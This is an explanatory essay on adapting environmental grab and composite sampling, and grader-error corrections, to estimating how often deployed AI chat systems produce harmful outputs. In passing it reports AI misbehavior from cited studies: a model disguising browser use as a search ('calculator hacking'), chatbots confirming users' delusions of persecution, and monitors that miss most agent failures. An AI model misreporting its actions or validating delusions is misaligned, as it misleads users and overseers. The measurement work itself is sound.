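# Grab and composite sampling for estimating how often deployed AI systems produce harmful outputs

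## Grab samples, composite samples and logs of AI use

A grab sample is a single unit taken at one place and time and tested by itself. A composite sample combines several units, called increments, and one test of the combination represents them all. Environmental scientists use both methods to monitor wastewater, soil, drinking water and animal tissue. They often choose composites because analyzing a sample in a laboratory costs far more than collecting it.

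Companies that run AI chat systems have a comparable problem. They store millions of conversations, a small and uncertain share of which contain harmful outputs, and checking each one costs money. Perhaps they could combine several conversations and check them together, as a laboratory does with water samples. No published study appears to have tried this on logged AI conversations and compared the resulting rate of harmful outputs with the rate from checking each conversation separately. The case for combining conversations rests on statistics developed for water, soil and blood, and on experiments in which AI models judged images, social-media posts or short answers.

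### Sampling a wastewater outfall

A factory that discharges treated wastewater into a river in the United States needs a permit, which specifies how to collect each sample of the wastewater. The Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) defines a grab sample as an individual sample that takes no more than 15 minutes to collect and represents conditions at that moment. A composite sample is collected over a longer period, either continuously or in separate portions, and represents average conditions over that period.

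Grab samples suit anything that would change or decay before a composite could reach the laboratory. The Rural Community Assistance Partnership's guide *Why Your Wastewater Permit Demands Different Sample Types* gives the example of pH, which the operator must analyze within 15 minutes of collection, less time than it takes to collect a composite. *Sampling Procedures* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a similar reason for taking grabs for cyanide and phenol, which react after collection. The current rule for permit applications, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also requires grabs for temperature, residual chlorine, oil and grease, *E. coli* and volatile organic compounds. EPA also recommends grabs for sampling discharges that start and stop, measuring concentrations at a particular moment, and checking composites.

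For most other pollutants, the applicant must collect a 24-hour composite from at least four grabs. Suppose an automatic sampler draws an equal portion into one jug every hour for a day. Ammonia stays at 2 milligrams per liter for 23 of those hours, and a fault raises it to 50 for the remaining hour. The combined sample will contain 4 milligrams per liter, which is the correct average for the day if the flow is steady. If the flow varies, the operator weights the portions by flow. A single grab would probably have shown 2 and missed the fault. But the composite would also show 4 if the plant had run at 4 all day, so it can't reveal whether there was a spike.

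EPA allows for this in toxicity tests, in which a laboratory exposes living organisms to the wastewater. It suggests 24-hour composites unless the discharge is likely to be more toxic at a certain time of day or compositing may dilute the toxicity. The manual also describes a sampler that stores each portion in its own bottle, which preserves a record of how the wastewater changed from hour to hour.

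### Coverage and fewer tests

Compositing covers a span of time or space, and it also reduces the number of laboratory tests. These benefits are easy to confuse because the 24-hour jug provides both. The factory could have had the same coverage by analyzing 24 grabs separately and averaging the results, but that would have taken 23 more analyses. The rule in the eCFR allows applicants to compute a daily average that way.

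Composite sampling is sometimes used only to reduce the number of analyses. The drinking-water section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lets states do this by allowing a laboratory to combine up to five samples. If the mixture reaches one-fifth of the legal limit for an inorganic chemical, the water system must take a follow-up sample at each sampling point within 14 days. The threshold is one-fifth because one sample at the limit, mixed with four clean ones, would produce a mixture at one-fifth of the limit. The follow-up is a form of retesting, which means testing a group's members individually after a suspicious combined result. EPA (1995), a volume on composite sampling, describes a national survey that collected 800 to 1,200 specimens of human fat tissue a year but analyzed only about 50 composites.

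The same volume traces group testing to work on plant viruses in 1936, when M. A. Watson let insects feed on host plants and used the number of plants that fell ill to estimate how often the insects transmitted a virus. In 1943 Robert Dorfman described a scheme for finding syphilis among US servicemen. A laboratory would mix portions of several men's blood and test the mixture once. A negative result cleared all of them, and a positive result meant testing each man's blood separately. A group of ten men therefore needed either one test or eleven, so the scheme saves tests when the disease is rare. Such a group is called a pool, and the number of units in it is the pool size, *k*. Environmental scientists later applied the method to soil, groundwater, fish and shellfish.

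They also found that no single design serves every purpose. EPA's *Guidance on Choosing a Sampling Design for Environmental Data Collection* (2002) deals separately with composites for estimating a mean, estimating a proportion, identifying which units carry a trait, and finding the most extreme units. Measuring how often an AI system produces harmful outputs means estimating a proportion. Finding its worst outputs is closer to finding extreme units, and a design that estimates the proportion well may be bad at finding them.

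### A log, a grader and a definition of harm

The basic unit is the conversation, meaning one logged exchange between a user and an AI system. The log takes the place of the river, and the laboratory test is replaced by a grader, which is a person or an AI model that decides whether a conversation is harmful.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation individually on several scales, using the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming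 a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculated that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The figure of 0.076% is a prevalence (*p*), the share of conversations that contain a harmful output of a defined kind. Severity is how much harm one output does or could do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked calculator hacking, in which an OpenAI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 in one model's live traffic, but most people would rate a single case as minor. A severe incident is a harmful output of high severity, and the rate of severe incidents (*q*) is far lower than the prevalence of harmful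 outputs in general.

These rates mean little without an exact definition of what the grader is counting and out of what total. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines the total as conversations in which US users seek support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the count as the number of these per calendar year in which the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Dividing the same count by all conversations would give a much smaller rate. The paper also reports that a search of an incident database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, found 8 matching US cases for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Those counts cannot be turned into a prevalence because nobody knows how many conversations they came from, a total that a log supplies.

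Graders may also judge either the user's words or the AI's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. That figure measures distress among users, and the model may have answered most of those messages well. The detection system in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines only the AI's responses, but the paper cautions that a flagged response is not evidence that any individual user came to harm. In what follows, "harmful output" likewise describes the output, regardless of what happened to the person who read it.

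Graders make mistakes. Sensitivity is the chance that a grader flags a harmful conversation, and specificity is the chance that it clears a harmless one. The screening model that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings on any scale, so the main grader never saw the rest. The main grader came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This is only modestly reassuring because the scale has just four levels, and a severe case rated as moderate still counts as within one level. Human experts are also an imperfect standard. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's responses in mental-health conversations were desirable.

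Low specificity distorts estimates most when harm is rare. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find about 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Unlike a river sample, stored text does not change in the minutes after collection, so the main reason for measuring pH or cyanide in grab samples rather than composites does not apply to logs. Pooling conversations also leaves each one separate and intact, so an analyst can retest any member of a pool for as long as the company keeps the log, much as with the sampler that fills a rack of bottles.

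Coverage is also easier to obtain, since an analyst can draw conversations at random from any period in the log, but it isn't automatic. The 1.5 million Claude conversations all came from about a week in December. Williams and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but they left out Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Pooling cannot restore what the log leaves out. Since coverage depends largely on how the analyst draws the sample, the main remaining benefit of pooling is fewer or cheaper tests.

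### Four meanings of "pooling conversations"

"Pooling conversations" could mean at least four things. Suppose an analyst has twenty conversations, and exactly one contains a harmful output.

The analyst might average a measurement over the batch. The grader reads all twenty conversations and returns one number, such as the share that are harmful (here 5%) or a mean severity score. This is like measuring ammonia in the 24-hour jug, except that text does not blend. EPA's definition of a composite covers both a physical mixture and a batch of unblended units that a laboratory tests as a group. A pool of conversations is always the second kind.

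The analyst might instead ask whether any conversation in the batch contains a harmful output. The right answer is yes whether one or seven of the twenty are harmful. Dorfman's pooled blood test works the same way. An analyst can estimate the prevalence among single conversations from the share of pools that test positive, provided that the grader does not miss one harmful conversation among nineteen harmless ones. Such a loss of sensitivity when a positive unit shares a pool with negative ones is called dilution.

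In a batched prompt, the grader receives all twenty conversations in one request and returns twenty verdicts. This isn't strictly a composite, because nothing is averaged or merged. It is more like a technician running twenty bottles through the machine in one session. The danger is that the verdict on one conversation may depend on the conversations near it or on its place in the list.

Finally, pooling can mean summarizing or clustering. Sharma and colleagues did this after the conversations had been graded individually. A model wrote a short description of the behavior in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without quoting anyone. For reality distortion, 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe ratings became 132 cluster descriptions, one of them about an AI that kept confirming users' claims of persecution. The method protects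 privacy and shows what the harm looks like, but it did not reduce the amount of grading because the grading came first.

A large random sample of conversations is a set of grab samples, not a composite. If an analyst draws 10,000 conversations at random over a month, grades each one separately and reports the average, the result covers the month as a composite would. But the averaging happens after the tests, so the analyst has to run 10,000 tests and keeps every individual result. The large ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues is of this type.

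Whether pooling improves on that approach depends on whether its estimate is unbiased, whether it costs less, and how much information it loses about severe incidents. An unbiased estimate would center on the true prevalence over many repetitions. Pooling clearly saves money on blood tests, because a laboratory pays about the same to analyze a mixture as a single sample. But an AI grader must still read all twenty conversations, and AI providers generally charge by the length of the text, so a saving here would have to be demonstrated. Severe incidents are already hard to measure with individual grading. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If one did appear in a pool, a single number or a single yes for the whole pool would not distinguish it from a minor lapse.

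## Estimating a rate from conversations graded one at a time

The baseline for pooling is a random sample of conversations graded one at a time. If *x* of the *n* sampled conversations are graded harmful, the estimated prevalence is *x*/*n*. This estimate is unbiased if every conversation had the same chance of selection and the grader makes no mistakes. However, *n* has to be very large when the harm is rare.

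### Sampling error and the rule of three

Each graded conversation counts as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. A score of this kind has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate, is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

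Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the analyst grades 10,000. The sample should contain about 10 harmful conversations, and the standard error is 0.032 percentage points, or 32% of the rate. Another sample of the same size could easily contain 7 or 13. When harm is rare, the relative error is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful conversations in the sample. Reducing it to 10% requires about 100 harmful conversations, which means grading 100,000 conversations in total, and reducing it to 1% requires grading 10 million.

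The textbook 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly with so few cases and can extend below zero. Sharma and colleagues used the Wilson score interval, which avoids this problem. For 10 cases in 10,000, it runs from 0.054% to 0.184%. Their sample of 1.5 million conversations gave much narrower intervals. For example, they estimated that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had actually taken up a distorted belief (interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

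If the sample contains no harmful conversations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. A better approach is to find the highest true rate, *p*, that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no harmful conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no harmful conversations in 10,000 puts the 95% upper bound near 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

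That bound is of little use for severe incidents. If one conversation in a million contains such an incident, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including any. With none in the sample, the analyst could say only that the rate was probably below 300 per million. The analyst would need to sample 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

The rule of three also assumes that the grader would have recognized a case. Sharma and colleagues detected no conversation in which a user had taken on the AI's moral judgments and later showed it, for instance by expressing regret. If the grader missed no cases, zero in 1.5 million conversations means a rate below about 2 per million. But the researchers don't treat this as evidence of absence, since users may regret something without returning to the conversation to say so. If a grader catches only a fraction Se of real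 cases, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × Se), but Se is unknown here.

### Conversations that share a user or a day

The standard error formula treats conversations as independent. Two conversations with the same person are usually more alike than two chosen at random, because one user may often ask about medication and another only about spreadsheets. If a sample consists of clusters of *b* conversations each, and any two in a cluster have correlation *r*, the variance of the estimate is larger than the formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

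design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1)*r*

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The 15,555 health conversations identified in them were heavily clustered, coming from only 754 users, or about 21 each. If the correlation between conversations from the same user were 0.05, the design effect would be about 2, and the sample would be worth roughly 7,900 independent conversations. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be worth about 3,200. A few very heavy users would reduce these figures further, because the formula assumes clusters of equal size.

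An AI grader rated about one in five of the health conversations as high-risk, and between 52% and 62% of users in each country had at least one high-risk conversation. If every user had 21 independent conversations at that rate, 99% would have had at least one. Some of the gap could come from people who rarely asked about health, and some from high-risk conversations being concentrated among particular users. Because of the clustering, the researchers treat their significance tests as only indicative.

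Repeated users are less of a problem when a company samples its own log. A random draw of 10,000 conversations from a log with hundreds of millions of users will seldom include the same person twice, so *b* is close to 1. Having many conversations from the same day is a bigger problem, because an extract from a log may cover only a few days.

Suppose prevalence averages 0.1% over the year, but the rate on any given day typically differs from that by about a third. This corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0001 between conversations on the same day. If the analyst takes all 10,000 conversations from one day, much like a single grab from the wastewater outfall, the design effect is still 2, and the relative error rises from 32% to 45%. Grading a million conversations from that day would only bring the error back down to 32%, because the rest comes from the choice of day. The ordinary formula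 would put the error for that million at about 3%. Spreading the original 10,000 conversations over 100 days would be as accurate as grading the million, with a hundredth of the grading.

Rates in real deployments vary over time. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when a new model replaced it, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also revising its system prompts and making other changes during those weeks, so we can't tell from the study how much of the variation came from users. Sharma and colleagues found a longer trend in conversations on which users had left feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The mix of people leaving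 feedback may also have changed, but it would still be risky to treat the study's main sample, from one week in December, as typical of the year.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp flags most of the harmful conversations and a few of the harmless ones. Together these make up the flag rate:

flag rate = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected prevalence:

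*p* = (flag rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI graders. It estimates a grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller collection of items whose true labels are known.

If the prevalence is 0.1% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, then among 10,000 conversations it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones. About 85% of its flags would be false, and the raw flag rate of 0.59% would be nearly six times the true prevalence. (Pooling changes this problem, since the grader then gives one verdict on a whole group.) This grader's flag rate overstates prevalence below about 4.8% and understates it above that level, where missed cases outnumber false alarms. *Measuring the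 Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same reversal for AI labels on content that breaks a platform's rules.

The correction removes the bias if the two error rates are known exactly, but it makes the estimate much noisier. In the example, the relative error rises from 32% to 86%, because the chance variation in the 50 false flags is almost as large as the number of true flags, which is 9. The analyst would have to grade about seven times as many conversations to get back to 32%. In roughly one sample in ten, the flag rate would fall below the false-positive rate, making the corrected prevalence negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the correction can produce negative estimates.

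Small errors in the assumed specificity distort the estimate even more. If the true specificity is 99.5% but the analyst believes it is 99.6%, the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, twice the true value. If the analyst believes it is 99.4%, the result is slightly below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. Here the denominator is 0.895, which is not small, and the error comes from the numerator, which is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

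People would have to label about 500,000 harmless conversations to measure an AI grader's specificity accurately enough, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. They could estimate a prevalence of 0.1% about as precisely with only 100,000 labels and no AI grader.

Having people check only the flagged conversations takes much less work. In the example, they would read 59 conversations instead of 10,000 and confirm about 9 as harmful. Dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 10, the correct number. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) made this kind of adjustment, though for users who mistreat AI systems rather than for harmful outputs. Two automatic detectors together flagged 3.00% of users' messages, but many of the flags were wrong. Of the messages flagged by the moderation system alone, only 8.1% were flagged correctly. Correcting for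 the wrong flags lowered the estimate to 0.90%.

Checking flags doesn't find the cases that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI graders monitoring agents that carry out transactions for customers, and found that the graders recognized only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. On one dataset the grader flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to use. With sensitivity that low, a flag rate near zero is very weak evidence that the true rate is low. The paper calculates that a flag rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, but offers this only as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity over patterns of failure, not single turns.

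Sensitivity also depends on which cases are in the log. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates misbehavior by coding agents from 0 to 4. It rated 97.6% of clear level-3 cases at least 3, but only 69% of borderline ones. The first figure comes from just 21 real transcripts, each rated ten times. A calibration set full of clear cases would therefore overstate the grader's sensitivity on ordinary traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends drawing the calibration set by the same random procedure as the main sample.

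The final margin of error should account for both clustering and uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for an AI grader that judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. The researchers randomly resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. An analyst working from a log could resample whole users or whole days in the same way.

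### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams and colleagues graded a large number of conversations one at a time and also tried to predict, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders based on GPT-5 checked that reply for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or reinforcing delusions, and nine covered mostly deceptive behavior, such as inventing facts. After the release, the same graders judged the new model's replies in live traffic.

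The 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the live results, although they revised their method once after the release. They made the predictions for earlier models retrospectively.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That scale suits the data because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. But a high correlation over such a wide range mainly shows that the method can separate common from rare misbehavior, and individual predictions can still be several times too high or too low. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that a typical prediction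 was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since at the live rate 700,000 conversations would contain nearly 250 cases, which gives a relative error of around 6%. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the live system perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

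Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have predicted 11.0 cases per 100,000, which is closer than the simulation's prediction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11, but no more accurate on average. Rates had changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those.

These comparisons test the simulation more than the grader. The same graders produced both sets of rates, so a tendency to flag harmless replies would raise both without affecting their agreement. A grader that flags only 35.2 replies per 100,000 can't be wrongly flagging many more than that, so its specificity must be at least about 99.96%, but some or most of its flags could still be false. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card similarly says that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false positives in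 the category for invented facts.

The researchers also reported what their audit could have missed. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior at a rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, or higher. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% overall chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds. In 700,000 conversations, a behavior at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, so fewer than ten appearances would be very unlikely. The rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower, but only if the audit caught every case.

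The audit of live traffic found nothing new. OpenAI says that, for behaviors it already tracks, the method can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterward.

People outside the company can't access its private log, so the researchers had each new model reply to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT traffic.

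### What published rates are shares of

Several other rates from deployed systems have appeared since 2025, and they are shares of quite different totals.

| Source | What was counted | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Claude.ai conversations in one week |
| Williams and colleagues | Harassment by GPT-5.4 | 0.063% | Replies in part of ChatGPT's live traffic |
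| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | Possible harassment by GPT-5.5 | 0.056% | Simulated turns, without other safeguards |
| OpenAI, sensitive conversations | Users' possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| OpenAI, sensitive conversations | Users' possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | High-risk health advice | 21% to 26% | Donated health conversations, by country |

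For psychosis or mania, OpenAI's figure for users is seven times its figure for messages, even though both describe the same traffic. A person who sends one worrying message among a hundred counts fully in the share of users but adds very little to the share of messages. For emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. None of OpenAI's figures is a rate of harmful outputs, and the two for suicide are harder to compare because their definitions also differ. The 0.15% of weekly users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

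Rates per reply and per conversation can also differ widely. If a conversation has ten replies and each has a 0.06% chance of being harmful, the rate per conversation is about 0.6% if harmful replies occur independently, but only 0.06% if all ten replies in an affected conversation are harmful. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports both kinds of rate from a two-week trial in which 45 people used a browser extension that checked chatbot replies for problems. The extension flagged about two in five of 6,674 replies, and about 65% of conversations had at least one flag. If every conversation had the average six replies and flags occurred independently, about 96% of conversations would have had at least one. Differences in conversation length would explain some of the gap. The rates are high partly because the extension also looked for common, minor problems.

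The health figures are high partly because they are calculated only from health conversations. The high-risk health conversations make up about 1.7% of all 202,590 conversations in the donated histories. The donors were paid volunteers from a crowdwork site, and the researchers say the rates do not describe whole countries.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also show that the rate depends on what the grader reads. They graded 5,657 of the conversations a second time, giving the grader a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation now counted as high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, since an exercise plan that suits most people may be dangerous for someone with a particular medical condition. Any method that treats each conversation as self-contained will therefore miss some harms, whether it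 grades conversations singly or in pools.

Published figures for the most severe behavior are mostly zeros or comparisons between models. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work with GPT-5.5, the monitor rated 0.01% of cases severity 3 and none severity 4, the highest level. OpenAI's account of the simulation method mentions about 120,000 such tasks. If the GPT-5.5 simulation used a similar number, finding no level-4 cases would put the upper bound on their rate at about 1 in 40,000, even with a perfect monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of improvement, but how often either model misbehaves can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

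## Averaged composites and when their mean is unbiased

Using averaged composites could take far fewer tests than grading conversations one at a time, but a composite's mean is unbiased only under a few conditions. Soil scientists can usually meet these conditions, but a grader reading a pool of conversations may not.

### From many increments to one reading

In *Applying Incremental Sampling Methodology to Soils Containing Heterogeneously Distributed Metallic Residues*, Clausen, Georgian and colleagues (2017) measured lead in an earth bank at a military shooting range in Vermont. They pushed a narrow corer 5 centimeters into the soil at evenly spaced points and combined the cores into one sample of more than a kilogram. In the laboratory they dried, sieved and ground the soil, then spread it in a thin layer. They took 20 small scoops from across the layer and measured the lead in the combined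 scoops, which weighed about 2 grams.

This procedure is called incremental sampling. ITRC's *Incremental Sampling Methodology (ISM) Update* (2020), a guide from a US council on environmental regulation, recommends 30 to 100 increments of equal mass, spread over the area without bias. It also recommends about three separate composites from the same area to see whether they agree.

Suppose a composite contains equal portions of *k* increments with concentrations *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. After complete mixing, its concentration is their average, (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₖ)/*k*. If each increment is drawn at random from the population, each concentration has an expected value equal to the population mean, μ. Their sum has an expected value of *k*μ, so their average has an expected value of μ. The composite's concentration is therefore an unbiased estimate of μ for any pool size, however skewed the concentrations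 are. It remains unbiased if neighboring increments are similar, although such similarity makes the estimate less precise.

Let *s*² be the variance between increments and *t*² the variance of the measurement error. If an analyst makes *m* composites of *k* increments each and measures each composite once, the mean of the *m* readings has this variance:

variance = *s*²/(*mk*) + *t*²/*m*

Mixing more increments into each composite reduces only the variance that comes from differences between increments, while reducing the variance from measurement error requires more measurements. The table compares three designs, with *m* = 10, *k* = 10 and *s* = 10.

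| Design | Measurements | Variance | Standard error if *t* = 1 | Standard error if *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* single units | 10 | *s*²/*m* + *t*²/*m* | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| *m* composites of *k* units | 10 | *s*²/(*mk*) + *t*²/*m* | 1.05 | 3.3 |
| *mk* single units | 100 | *s*²/(*mk*) + *t*²/(*mk*) | 1.00 | 1.4 |

Ten composites of ten units each estimate the mean almost as well as 100 separate measurements if the test is accurate, but only slightly better than ten single units if it is inaccurate. Patil, Gore and Taillie note in a book on composite sampling that compositing loses no information about the mean under ideal conditions. ITRC estimates that errors from collecting and subsampling soil are at least ten times as large as laboratory errors, so soil is close to the accurate-test case.

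### What can bias the mean

Investigators of fuel spills often sample where the soil is stained or smells of fuel, rather than at random. *Incremental sampling methodology for petroleum hydrocarbon contaminated soils* (Hyde, Ma and colleagues, 2018) compared this usual method with 30-increment composites at a fuel depot in Saskatoon, Canada. For one group of heavier hydrocarbons, the usual method gave an estimate of the volume of contaminated soil that was about 75% higher. It also used far fewer samples, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But a composite made only from stained soil would also be biased, as would a pool of conversations that users had reported.

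Mixing matters because the laboratory measures only a small part of the composite. EPA's *Comparison of Discrete (Grab) Sampling with Incremental Composite Sampling* explains that soil particles separate by size when stirred or transported, so a single scoop can be strongly biased. Incomplete mixing causes bias when the contaminant affects what ends up in the scoop, for example when lead clings to fine particles that sink to the bottom. If the scoop instead contains too much of whichever increment went in last, the reading is noisier but still unbiased, because any increment could have gone in last.

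Even when it causes no bias, uneven mixing can make compositing not worth doing. *Multiple Increment Sampling*, a guide to sampling software by the US national laboratory PNNL, says that too much variation in blending cancels the cost advantage. *Determining the Optimum Number of Increments in Composite Sampling* (Hathaway, Schaalje and colleagues, 2008) found that the best number of increments depends significantly on the amount of this variation.

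An AI grader could also weight the conversations in a pool unevenly. Giving most weight to those at the start of the prompt wouldn't bias its average if the order was random, but the average would be too low if the grader tended to overlook harmful conversations surrounded by harmless ones.

The reading must also rise in proportion to the true average. A grader that returns 5% when one conversation in 20 is harmful must return 10% when two are. The reading must also be free of any offset, which is a constant error in one direction. If an instrument always reads 0.5 too high, the mean of a thousand composites is also 0.5 too high.

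Combining units can change what the laboratory measures. EPA's *Composite Sampling* (1995) notes that volatile chemicals may evaporate during mixing, which would make the composite measurement too low. It also describes a study of allergens in household dust from 15 homes. A technician vacuumed the floor, furniture and window coverings, first separately and then into one composite. The composite measurement was usually close to the average of the separate ones, but it tended to be higher when one object contained much more allergen than the others. This may be because the technician spent equal time on each object, which doesn't guarantee equal amounts of dust.

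Hyde and colleagues tested the averaging on three frozen soil cores. From each, they analyzed one composite of 30 increments and 30 separate samples. In one core, light hydrocarbons measured 140 milligrams per kilogram in both the composite and the average of the separate samples, while benzene measured 35 in the composite and 38 in the average. In another core, the composite and the average were 45 and 51 for light hydrocarbons, and 15 and 13 for benzene. Chance could explain these differences, given the standard errors of 1.2 to 3.1 for the separate samples, but so few cores can't rule out a bias of several percent. In the third core, which was nearly clean, the separate samples averaged 0.99 milligrams of light hydrocarbons per kilogram, and the composite contained no detectable amount.

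### Equal portions and the choice of average

Combining unequal portions of the samples gives a weighted average instead of their simple mean. Fabrizio, Frank and Savino (1995), in *Procedures for formation of composite samples from segmented populations*, used simulations to study composites of fish, which vary in weight. They recommend blending each fish separately and then combining equal portions of the blends, which gives an unbiased estimate of the mean concentration per fish.

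Suppose a 1-kilogram fish contains 0.2 milligrams of mercury per kilogram and a 4-kilogram fish contains 1.0. Blending equal portions of each gives 0.6, the average per fish. Blending the two whole fish gives 0.84, the average per kilogram of fish, because four-fifths of the mixture comes from the larger one. The second average may matter more to someone who eats both.

Wastewater sampling involves the same choice. A factory might discharge 1 million liters an hour during a 12-hour day shift, with 10 milligrams of ammonia per liter, and 250,000 liters an hour during the 12-hour night, with 2 milligrams per liter. If the sampler takes an equal portion every hour, the composite is time-weighted and contains 6 milligrams per liter. If the portions are proportional to the flow, it contains 8.4. Multiplying 8.4 by the day's 15 million liters gives 126 kilograms of ammonia, the amount actually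 discharged, while the time-weighted figure would give only 90 kilograms. The time-weighted figure is the right one for estimating the average concentration over the 24 hours.

There are at least three ways to average the harm rate in an AI log: per conversation, per user and per token (a short piece of text). Suppose 900 light users have one conversation each and 100 heavy users have 21 each. Light users' conversations are 1,000 tokens long, and 0.1% of them are harmful. Heavy users' conversations are 5,000 tokens long, and 1% of them are harmful.

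In this log, 0.73% of conversations are harmful. Averaging the rates of individual users gives 0.19%, because the heavy users are only a tenth of users. Weighting conversations by length gives 0.93%, the share of all tokens that belong to harmful conversations. An analyst could get this last figure by accident, for instance by sampling random passages from the log, since long conversations fill more of it.

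No weighting of this kind gives the share of users who had at least one harmful conversation. That share is about 2% if harmful conversations occur independently, and calculating it requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person. OpenAI reports this type of share for weekly users who show signs of distress.

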